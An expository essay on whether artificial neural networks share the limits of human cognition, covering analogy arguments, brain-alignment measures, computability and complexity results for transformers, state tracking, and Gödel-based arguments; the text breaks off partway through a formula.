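# Whether artificial neural networks share the limits of human cognition

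## What it would mean for networks to share human limits

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units, and training sets the strength of each connection. Engineers based the idea loosely on the brain, where nerve cells signal to one another across connections that change with experience. These networks now recognise images, play board games and write text. Because networks resemble brains and brains have limits, someone might infer that networks have the same limits. They might then expect a language model to lose track of long lists the way people do, or expect machines in general to get stuck on roughly the same problems as people.

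The argument that networks share human limits is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: one thing resembles another in certain known respects, the first has some further feature, and so the second probably has it too. One of its examples is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid's facts were right, but they gave his conclusion very little support because nobody knew which of those features, if any, life depends on. The argument about networks has the same weakness, and it is harder to assess because "limit" can mean at least five different things and "resemble" at least four.

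### Kinds of limit

Computability limits apply to every step-by-step procedure, however much time and memory it has. For example, it follows from Alan Turing's 1936 work that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will get stuck in an endless loop.

A tractability limit leaves a task possible in principle and hopeless in practice. A driver who wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns could compare every route, but there are about 60 quadrillion of them, and the 21st town multiplies that by 20. (Cleverer methods handle 20 towns easily. Nobody has found one that stays fast on every large case.)

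Limits of time and memory are more specific to each system, since they depend on how much time and memory a particular brain or machine has. A person who hears a phone number and then has to answer a question will often forget the number. This is a failure of working memory, the small store that holds information during a task.

The available evidence limits what can be learned from data. For example, two dinners at a restaurant do not show how good the kitchen is on an average night, and a cleverer diner with no other information could judge it little better.

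Humans may also be limited in what they can understand. A dog can go to the vet every year and never grasp what a vaccination is. Some philosophers suspect that there are likewise truths that humans could never grasp, however hard they tried, and call this condition cognitive closure.

A neural network, like a spreadsheet, has computability limits because it is a computer program, whether or not it resembles a brain. Its resemblance to a brain is a reason to expect a shared limit only if that limit comes from something particular about brains.

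### Limited time, computation and communication

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) offers one account of what that something might be. It traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to three shortages.

The first limit is time. Even someone who spends a whole life learning gets less than a million hours of experience, and to survive, people had to recognise dangers such as tigers without seeing thousands of examples. A learner with so little data needs a good inductive bias, meaning whatever besides the data influences its conclusions. How long people expect to live also affects how long they should explore before relying on what they know, because information is more useful to someone who will have many chances to use it.

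People also have limited computation, because each has one brain with a fixed capacity. Griffiths thinks this is why they break problems into subgoals. His best example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every position, which never takes more than 20 moves, but these solutions have little structure and are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their whole method fits in a booklet. It combines intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, with a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences.

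The third limit is on communication. Nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, and Griffiths sees language, teaching and the slow build-up of culture as ways to work around this limit.

The communication limit hardly applies to a network in a data centre, because its knowledge is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Such a network also avoids much of the time limit. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. The essay *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly equates the 4.9 million training games of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, to 559 years of non-stop human play. Owners can ease the limit on computation by adding machines, but problems still become intractable at somewhat larger sizes.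 A computer 20 times as fast that still compared every route would manage 21 towns in the time that 20 took before.

Griffiths accepts that some machines could face constraints like those on humans. Data are scarce in particle physics and cosmology, even for well-funded laboratories, and a program that adapts to a new user has to learn quickly from very little. His closest example is a space probe, which must act on its own with little power and a slow, low-bandwidth connection to Earth. He would expect such a machine to show some of the traits we associate with human intelligence.

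If Griffiths is right, several human limits come from the circumstances in which brains have to work, so a machine in other circumstances need not have them even if its wiring matched ours. That would weaken the inference from resemblance. Griffiths argues from the structure of the problems and from well-chosen examples, without an experiment that varies the three shortages one at a time. His argument therefore supports the claim that machines could escape these limits better than it shows which human traits each shortage explains. A language model that learns from human writing may still pick up human habits, such as setting subgoals, without facing the shortages that produced them.

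### Units, layers and transformers

To judge what networks and brains have in common, it helps to know what is inside a network. A unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength (its weight), adds the results together with a fixed offset, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −3 and an offset of 0.2, and *f* replaces negative sums with zero. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 2 − 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which the unit outputs. If the second input rises to 1, the sum falls to −0.8 and the unit outputs 0. Without a nonlinear function such as *f*, a large network could do no more than a small one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

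Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In an image network, the first layer receives pixel values and the last might produce a score for "cat". During training, a program compares the output with the desired one, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a very large number of times.

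The transformer is the network design behind current language models. It turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and updates those lists layer by layer. Within a layer, ordinary units work on each position separately, and a second operation, attention, moves information between positions. In "Maria lent Tom her bike because his had a flat tyre", the position of "his" needs something from the position of "Tom". Each position therefore produces a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, all of them lists of numbers. The transformer compares the query at position *i* with the key at position *j* and converts the match into a share:

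aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the sum in the denominator makes the shares for position *i* add up to one. Position *i* then receives a mix of the positions' values in those proportions. In models that write text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Such a model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model has a fixed number of layers, so it computes each token's probabilities in a fixed number of processing stages. Chain of thought allows more stages before the answer, because the model first writes out intermediate steps, which become part of its input. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before it gives 408. Paper helps a person in much the same way, so a fair comparison has to give the person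 and the model the same aids.

### Kinds of resemblance

The most familiar resemblance between biological and artificial neurons is that both combine signals from many others, transform the total and pass it on. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* finds several standard objections to this likeness weaker than they look. For instance, real neurons fire in all-or-nothing spikes while artificial ones pass on graded numbers, but the rate of spiking is itself a graded number. Other differences remain. Hormones alter how real neurons behave, and the glial cells around them process signals too. When the essay was written, nobody had convincingly shown that the brain uses backpropagation, the standard method of passing errors backwards through a network in training. The essay also points out that image networks process pictures in a hierarchy, from edges up to objects,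 as the visual brain does, because their designers built the hierarchy in. This resemblance is therefore poor evidence that networks also resemble brains in ways nobody designed.

Networks and brains can also be alike in behaviour. Some early networks guessed the hidden parts of half-covered words much as human readers do. Shared errors of this sort are better evidence of likeness than shared successes, because different methods can produce the same right answer. But networks also make some errors that people clearly don't. An image network that has recognised a panda can classify it as a gibbon after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice.

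But behaviour is a poor guide to mechanism, meaning the parts and steps that produce the behaviour. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) repeats an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao, in which two students pass the same exam, one because she understood the material and the other because he cheated. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) uses two mantelpiece clocks that look alike and keep the same time, one by clockwork and one with a chip. The clocks are the better example here because they also differ in their limits. The clockwork one stops if nobody winds it, and its owner could not learn that by studying the digital one.

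Internal representations, the patterns of activity that an image or a sentence produces inside each system, are a level between behaviour and mechanism. Most claims that networks are "brain-like" are based on these representations.

### How researchers measure brain alignment

Brain alignment is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity on the same images or sentences. In a typical study, *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues used recordings of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for nerve activity. They ran the same clips through 47 networks and reduced each layer's activity to 5,919 numbers per clip. Then, for every small patch of visual cortex, they found the weighted sum of those numbers that best matched the recorded response, penalizing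 large weights to avoid fitting noise. They fitted the weights on 1,000 of the clips and scored the predictions on the other 102.

Researchers keep the map linear because a more flexible one could do the brain-like processing itself, and they would then mistakenly attribute that processing to the network.

Fitting thousands of weights takes a lot of stimuli. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) had many participants but too few stimuli for each, so it used the other common method, representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitting. This method measures how different the brain responses are for every pair of stimuli, does the same for the network's responses, and correlates the two sets of differences.

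Either way the raw score means little by itself, because brain recordings are noisy. Show someone the same clip twice and the scanner returns two different responses. Even a perfect model of the repeatable part would miss the rest, and the best score that it could reach is the noise ceiling. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the standard formula for responses averaged over *n* repeats, with the score measured as a correlation:

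ceiling = √( signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n) )

If the noise variance is three times the signal variance, three repeats give a ceiling of about 0.71 and ten repeats about 0.88. A network that scores 0.6 on the ten-repeat data has reached 68% of that ceiling.

Researchers have to estimate the ceiling because they cannot observe the signal without the noise. Maier and colleagues analyzed the common estimators and found that they come out too low in various settings. This happens, for example, when one method pools recordings whose repeatable responses differ from trial to trial, as they do between people. Percentages of the ceiling are therefore less certain than they look, since an estimate that is too low inflates them. If the ceiling is really 0.88 but is estimated at 0.70, a network's score of 0.6 becomes 86% of the ceiling instead of 68%.

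Höfling and colleagues found that very different networks tied for the top score at predicting brain responses. Some had learned from video, some from pairs of images and captions, and one from the three-dimensional layout of scenes. On the linear measure, the best of them predicted a person's responses as well as another person's brain did, or better. Another person's brain does not set an upper limit on prediction, because that person's recording is noisy too. The researchers also tested whether a network that matched one visual region related to the other regions as that region does, and every network fell short of a human brain. If networks with such different designs and training get the same score, we cannot use the score to determine which of them, if any, works the way the brain does.

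A network might also score well because its activity tracks simple features of the language, such as when words begin or how common they are. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared language models with controls designed to be uninformative, including random numbers of the same dimensions and the model's own activity shifted in time, and found no case in which a model passed all the controls. I would not rely on that result, because it comes from a single-author preprint and only 35 of its 414 predictive comparisons had a positive raw score to begin with. The controls are still a good idea, and a high score obtained without them deserves some suspicion.

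### When a limit carries over

If a network does what people do, its activity should correlate with human data. Guest and Martin argue that many researchers commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent by writing as though a correlation shows that the network does what people do. They also point out that researchers apply a double standard, counting good matches as evidence that a network is human-like but rarely counting failures such as the panda as evidence that it is not. Failures lead to calls for a better network instead.

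A correlation can make a hypothesis more likely without proving it, but it is weaker evidence if rival hypotheses predict the same correlation. The tie between such different networks suggests that rival hypotheses often do so here.

Most philosophers who have asked what justifies an inference from analogy settle on something close to causation. Mary Hesse, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, requires that the features two things share be causally related to the inferred feature, and that the two not differ in anything essential to that relation. The encyclopedia entry objects that this is too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, with no known causal link between those properties and that attraction. He was right, but he had concluded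 only that someone should do the experiment. Resemblance to the brain can likewise justify testing whether networks share human limits.

Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, has the opposite worry, that a causal link is not enough. Living underwater is causally connected with having gills, yet whales live underwater and have lungs. A whale lives in the sea by different means than a fish, so it lacks some of the fish's limits but must come up for air. The example fits networks rather well, since a network may do the same task as a person by different means and so have different limits.

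A human limit carries over to networks only if a shared feature causes the limit in people, the network has that feature in the form that causes the limit, and the limit remains when engineers enlarge or redesign the network. For example, brains and networks both store knowledge in the strengths of connections, which is a fairly deep resemblance. But people are slow to pass on knowledge because nobody can read those strengths out of a living brain and write them into another. Networks don't share this limit, because anybody with a network's file can copy its connection strengths.

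Differences between networks and brains need the same scrutiny. Networks have no hormones or glial cells, but this exempts them from a human limit only if hormones or glial cells cause that limit.

Five questions follow for any limit that people and networks are supposed to share:

1. What exactly is the human limit, and of which kind?
2. What does the network have in common with the brain: wiring, representations, behaviour or mechanism?
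3. Does the network show the limit when it has the same aids as a person?
4. Does the common feature cause the limit in both?
5. Does the limit yield to scale or redesign?

The fourth is the hardest. In a network, researchers can remove the suspected feature, train again and see whether the limit disappears. They can hardly ever do that to a person, so the evidence about people is usually indirect.

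## What a network of simple units can compute

Mathematicians have proved many results about what networks can and cannot compute. A proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, whatever its size or training, so it can settle questions that experiments leave open. But networks that break the assumptions may behave differently, and several of the best-known theorems assume features that no brain or chip has, such as numbers with unlimited digits.

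### Threshold units and finite automata

The earliest work of this kind was an attempt to explain the mind. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) treated nerve cells as logical switches that either fire or stay silent. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a cell fires when a fixed number of its excitatory inputs are active together, unless an inhibitory input is active. They also assumed that signals take the same time to cross every connection and that the wiring never changes. They knew that wiring changes in a brain that learns, but they argued that a net with fixed wiring and loops can do the same job as one whose wiring changes.

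McCulloch and Pitts used a net to model an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for only a moment can feel hot. In their net, the unit for "cold" fires if the cold receptor stays active for two time steps. The unit for "hot" fires if the heat receptor is active, or if the cold receptor is active once and then stops. They noted that other nets would produce the same illusion, so their mechanism was possible but not necessarily the real one.

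McCulloch and Pitts stated, without proof, that a net with a tape attached could compute the same things as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite set of rules and can write on an unlimited tape. They thought a net without a tape could compute only some of those things. Later writers often credited them with proving that their nets can compute anything a digital computer can, but Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that they did not prove this.

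Stephen Kleene, who found McCulloch and Pitts's treatment of loops obscure, proved in a 1956 paper that nets of threshold units can do exactly what finite automata can. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. A turnstile is a simple example, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. A net can do no more than a finite automaton because its patterns of activity are its states. A net of *n* on-off units has at most 2ⁿ such patterns, and the current pattern and the next input determine the next pattern.

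Finite automata cannot check whether brackets balance in formulas of unlimited length. Suppose a net has ten on-off units, and so 1,024 possible patterns. It might have read any number of opening brackets from 0 to 1,024, which makes 1,025 cases, so at least two cases must leave it in the same pattern. The net will then respond identically to the same later input in both cases, although they need different numbers of closing brackets.

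A brain with finitely many distinguishable states has this limit too, but it doesn't explain where people fail. Three hundred on-off units have more possible patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet most readers get lost in a sentence with three or four clauses nested inside each other.

McCulloch and Pitts thought that the match between nets with a tape and Turing machines gave "a psychological justification" for Turing's definition of what is computable, because a Turing machine could compute any number an organism could. Piccinini observes that this argument assumes brains have the same limits as the nets. McCulloch and Pitts made this inference from networks to brains when they introduced the networks, but they did not defend the assumption.

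### Approximating any function

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved what people now call universal approximation. Take any continuous function *f* on a bounded region and any error ε, however small. Then there is a network with a single layer of S-shaped units σ between its inputs and its output such that, for every input *x* in the region,

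| f(x) − Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) | < ε

When a network has only one input, a unit with a very large weight outputs almost 0 up to some point and almost 1 after it. Subtracting this step from one that starts slightly earlier leaves a narrow bar. Enough bars of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

This theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. It therefore doesn't show that a network can learn everything, although people sometimes cite it that way. Some researchers even claim to have proved that no feasible method could learn human-like behaviour from data. The theorem also doesn't limit the network's size. For a function with 20 inputs and ten slices per input range, the bar-chart method has to cover 10²⁰ cells. The theorem guarantees nothing outside the chosen region.

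A neural network's ability to approximate any continuous function is not evidence that it resembles a brain. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, and this gives no reason to expect polynomials to share the limits of human thought.

### What unlimited precision buys

A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a finite recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine if its weights are exact fractions and its units hold exact values. One such network, with 886 units, can run any program. Kleene's result doesn't apply to these networks because their units can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas his could only be on or off.

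The trick is to store the whole tape in the digits of a number. Write each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, in base 4. The symbols 1, 0, 1 become

q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375

To read the first symbol, a unit computes 4q − 2, then changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Here 4q − 2 is 1.4375, so the unit outputs 1, which is the correct symbol. To put a new 0 in front, the network replaces q with q/4 + 1/4. Two such numbers represent the full tape, one for each side of the place where the machine is reading.

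Each symbol takes two binary digits, so a standard 32-bit number, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, can hold about 12 symbols. Noise lowers that limit further, because if q is off by as little as 0.001 in either direction, the network can no longer read the fifth symbol reliably. Each time the network removes a symbol from the front, it also multiplies the error by four.

Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that a finite recurrent network can compute no more than a finite automaton if every step adds noise and the network must still answer reliably. The result holds for a broad and realistic class of noise, even in small amounts. Maass and Sontag later showed that with common kinds of noise such as Gaussian noise, which is occasionally very large, the network cannot even compute everything that finite automata can.

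Real nerve cells are noisy, so a brain cannot store a long tape in the exact firing rate of one cell. Computer chips handle noise by restoring each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, which limits them to a fixed number of digits. Both are therefore finite automata unless they can write to something outside themselves, which both can do.

### Transformers that answer at once

A transformer that gives its answer in a single pass has no loops. Longer text makes the network wider, since every position has its own units, but not deeper. Researchers therefore compare it with circuits of logic gates rather than with automata. The relevant class is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs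 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the text length, which gives each number about enough binary digits to count positions. Going from a thousand tokens to a million, for example, doubles the number of digits. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain the core of such proofs in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*: small circuits can imitate the parts of a transformer layer, including the averaging in attention, and these circuits can be joined end to end. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit.

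*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the limit holds even at numerical precision far beyond anything practical. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* attributes the limit to the way transformers process all positions in parallel, which is also what lets engineers train them at such a large scale. It predicts similar limits for any design that is as parallel.

All of this assumes that some problems solvable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the input length) lie outside TC⁰, which nobody has proved. Most specialists believe that many do, including the problem of deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network, such as two stations on a railway map. *Let Me Think!* (2025) correctly treats the TC⁰ result as evidence, rather than proof, that a transformer cannot answer that question directly.

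### Transformers that write out their steps

Chain of thought changes the picture because each token that a model writes carries a result from its last layer back to its first. How much this helps depends on the number of steps, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and later researchers worked out:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What transformers can then solve |
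|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | Everything that finite automata can, and some other problems |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Everything that a Turing machine can |

The proofs use the text the model writes as the Turing machine's tape. At each step the model writes down what the machine does, including which way it moves. The transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's current position, then finds the symbol there by looking up what the machine wrote the last time it was at that position. Merrill and Sabharwal needed a slightly idealised transformer for this, whose attention spreads evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest.

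Recent work has removed some of the idealised assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that ordinary attention is enough, given unlimited steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that polynomially many steps suffice for every polynomial-time problem, even at fixed numerical precision. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) cites further results for transformers of fixed bit size.

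These theorems concern what a network could compute with some choice of weights, and a trained model may have different ones. A polynomial number of steps can also be too large to run in practice, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. A real model can read only a fixed length of text, for example 256,000 tokens, so it is again a finite automaton, although an astronomically large one. To get past that limit, it needs somewhere else to store text. Language-model agents, which are programs that run a model repeatedly and give it files and tools, provide this storage, which serves as the tape that McCulloch and Pitts had in mind.

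### Tracking five cups

State tracking is the task of following a situation through a series of changes, such as working out where a ball is after the cups hiding it have been swapped *n* times. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 5. The ball moves to position 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 2. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use a puzzle of this sort as their model of state tracking in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives chess positions and the values of variables in a computer program as other examples.

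Suppose a transformer reads the whole list and must name the position with its very next token. One method is to merge neighbouring swaps in rounds. The first round turns each pair of swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups, the next merges pairs of those rearrangements, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for a million. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the same method for a simpler problem, whether a light switch has flipped an odd or an even number of times. Longer lists need more rounds, so beyond some length a network with a fixed number of layers has too few layers to finish.

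A shallow circuit can track the light switch by counting the flips, because their order doesn't matter. The order of cup swaps does matter, but mathematicians can still break the shuffles of up to four cups into a few stages of counting. The shuffles of five cups can't be broken down this way, and David Barrington proved in 1989 that following them is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most specialists believe, then no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through lists of swaps of every length in a single pass.

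This result is weaker than it sounds. If one layer can carry out one round of merging, 20 layers would handle a million swaps. GPT-3 had 96 layers and could not take a list that long as input. When a large model fails on a list of 30 swaps, it is more likely that it did not learn the method in training than that it has too few layers. Merrill and colleagues did find that transformers with a fixed number of layers failed to learn such problems and also struggled with some easier ones. A simple recurrent network learned the hard problem with one layer.

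The task becomes easy when the model writes out its steps. After each swap, it writes the ball's new position, which depends only on the old position and the current swap. There are five positions and ten possible swaps, so the model has to handle 50 cases. It can still make mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting through a thousand swaps without an error is about 37%.

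*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) tested models on 100 video clips, each showing three identical cups or cards and five swaps in about 12 seconds. Every model tested as released scored close to one in three, the rate expected from guessing, and accuracy fell sharply after even one swap. Some models wrote out the swaps in a logical order but misidentified which cups had moved. Liu and Lee then trained one model, Molmo2, on 300 text-only examples to write the object's coordinates every half second before answering. The training took three minutes on one chip and raised accuracy to 91%.

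They explain the original failures partly by the theorem about five objects, but that doesn't fit their test, which had three objects and five swaps. A fixed-depth transformer could in principle handle that easily, so the failures must come from what the models had learned to perceive and do. The success of the written coordinates is better evidence because it shows that a small change in how the model works can overcome the failure.

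People find the ordinary shell game easy because they have to remember only one ball's position. Remembering several is harder. In *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability* (2020), Pailian, Carey and colleagues hid two to four coloured pompoms under cups, swapped the cups up to four times, and only then showed a pompom of the colour to find. The 21 adults also had to say two digits aloud, to stop them rehearsing the colours in words. Without swaps, they were right more than 96% of the time. Their accuracy fell with each additional swap, and faster with three or four pompoms than with two. Griffin, a grey parrot, did as well as the adults or better in 12 of the 14 combinations of objects and swaps.

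The participants had no paper. With it, a person could write down the arrangement after each swap, use it for the next one, and forget everything else. A long list would then take patience and care but hardly any memory. The model's chain of thought helps in the same way, which may suggest that people and the model share the same limit but does not prove it.

The theorem about transformers does not explain why the adults had trouble with four objects and four swaps, because it concerns very long lists and a system that cannot carry a result forward from one swap to the next. A brain can carry results forward because it has loops and the swaps reach it one at a time. Liu and Lee suggest that eye movements act as a "physical" chain of thought, though they did not test this. People have difficulty holding and updating several items at once, whereas a single-pass transformer is limited by its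 depth.

Changing a network's design can also remove the depth limit. Merrill and colleagues showed that the usual form of state-space models, a newer design that resembles recurrent networks, has the same limit as transformers, and that a small change to how these models update their state removes it. *M²RNN* (2026) proposes a fully recurrent design for language modelling at scale. Engineers gave up loops to make training faster, and they can restore them with some loss of speed.

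### Whether mathematicians exceed every formal system

Some philosophers and scientists think that the human mind has no computability limit of the kind that networks have. Their argument starts from Kurt Gödel's work on formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic, whose axioms a computer could list, cannot prove every arithmetical truth. In particular, it cannot prove the statement that the system itself is consistent. The philosopher John Lucas published an argument from this to human minds in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books of 1989 and 1994. It runs roughly as follows:

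1. Suppose that a computer program captures everything a human mathematician can prove. Then some formal system S captures it too.
2. If S is consistent, S cannot prove that S is consistent.
3. The mathematician can see that S is consistent.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that S cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer could simulate. If he is right, the basic limits of computation apply to artificial neural networks but not to human cognition.

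Most replies are objections to step 3. Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that Gödel's theorem shows the mathematician only that if S is consistent, then a certain statement that S cannot prove is true. S can prove this conditional too. The mathematician has an advantage only if he knows that S is consistent, which would be hard to know about a system enormous enough to capture a whole human mind, since experts have misjudged far smaller systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, was about to publish the second volume of his life's work in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from its axioms.

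Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that people might be machines without being able to find out which machines they are. Someone who doesn't know which system S describes them cannot check whether it is consistent.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, objects to applying Gödel's theorem to people at all. He argues that doing so requires assuming that they never make mistakes and that they reason only by formal rules. Psychologists have plenty of evidence against both assumptions. The assumption of perfect consistency is especially fragile because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a single pair of inconsistent beliefs would let S prove that 0 = 1.

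Defenders can answer that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that the argument is about the ideal they are working towards. But then defenders have to show that the corrected mathematics would be consistent, which is the same difficulty as in step 3.

Charlesworth's objection applies to networks too. A language model makes mistakes and contradicts itself, so its answers are not the theorems of a consistent formal system, and it can assert that S is consistent without violating Gödel's theorems. Like people, it can guess at truths it has no proof of. Alan Turing made the general point in a 1947 lecture, when he said that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.

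Gödel drew a more careful conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he held that either no program can simulate the human mind, or there are arithmetical truths that the mind can never master. Charlesworth thinks that even Gödel's argument for this conclusion needs the same two false assumptions. These replies show that Gödel's theorem is no reason to think a computer couldn't simulate a brain, but they don't prove that one could.

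### The inference in reverse

In Mind Matters' *Artificial neural networks can show that the mind isn't the brain*, the computer engineer Eric Holloway infers the limits of brains from the limits of networks, the reverse of the usual inference. He argues that networks are an improved version of the brain, so the brain cannot do anything that networks cannot. Because he also holds that humans can do things that networks cannot, he concludes that the mind must be more than the brain.

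The argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true. One premise is that networks are at least as capable as brains. Holloway supports it by saying that a neuron is essentially a threshold unit, that threshold units cannot learn by backpropagation because their output jumps instead of changing smoothly, and that backpropagation is the only effective way to train a network. He cites the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the neuron, but in that model's equations voltage and current change smoothly. Engineers also train networks of spiking units, usually by treating the jump as a slope during training. And a threshold net can do everything a finite automaton can, however its weights were set. Difficulty in training a system by one method does not limit what it can compute, or even what it can learn by other methods.

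Holloway also mentions, among other differences, that brains rely on feedback much more than artificial networks do. This undermines his premise. Feedback lets a single-layer recurrent network follow five cups through a list of any length, which a transformer of any fixed depth probably cannot do in one pass. A brain with loops may therefore be able to do things that a particular network without loops cannot, even if the mind is entirely physical.

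Holloway's other premise is that humans can do things networks can never do, which he infers from what networks had failed to do when he wrote. That inference is risky. Before Molmo2's three minutes of training, its failure on the shell-game videos would have looked like another example of something only minds can do. Holloway's conclusion requires a task that people can do and no possible network could, whatever its size, design or training. Lucas and Penrose claimed that Gödel's theorem provides one, but without their argument Holloway has no candidate.

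### Limits that belong to every computer

A program can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether this program would ever stop, since knowing would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. This limit applies to any network that runs on a computer. It also applies to a person who follows rules with pencil and paper, because Turing designed his machine to imitate such a person.

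The limit on what computers can compute applies to everything brains do if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Nobody has proved that it could, but after decades of trying, nobody has identified a task that people can reliably do and a computer provably cannot. The most reasonable view is therefore that brains have this limit too. Brains and networks also both have finite memory, which both can extend by writing things down.

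Every computer has both limits, and a brain would still have both if its cells worked on an entirely different principle. The only limit here that comes from how a network is built is the fixed depth of a single-pass transformer, and brains appear not to have that limit.

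## A claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Even if some choice of weights would let a network do a task, training still has to find those weights, which can be hard even for very small networks. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units, two of which feed the third, can classify a given set of examples without a mistake.

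NP is a family of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, anyone can check whether a proposed round trip through 20 towns is under 1,000 kilometres by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in the family, and NP-complete if it also belongs to the family. Most specialists believe no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

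Engineers still train far larger networks every day. Blum and Rivest's result concerns the worst case, so at most it rules out a method that is fast on every set of examples. The sets engineers use may be much easier, and engineers usually accept some mistakes. The dispute over a more ambitious theorem is also about this difference between the worst case and practice.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

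In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no feasible method can produce human-like AI by learning from data. They wanted to answer people who call human-level AI inevitable and to discourage psychologists from treating AI systems as models of the mind.

Van Rooij and colleagues base their argument on an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The researchers also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so at least one program that behaves like a human exists.

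Each example is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of binary digits, and *n* is the maximum length of a situation. The pairs come from a distribution *D*, which fixes how likely each pair is. Ingenia has to find a program *A* whose description is no longer than a given number *K*, which is in effect the memory available for storing it. For situations drawn from *D*, the program must satisfy

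Pr[ A(s) ∈ Bₛ ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

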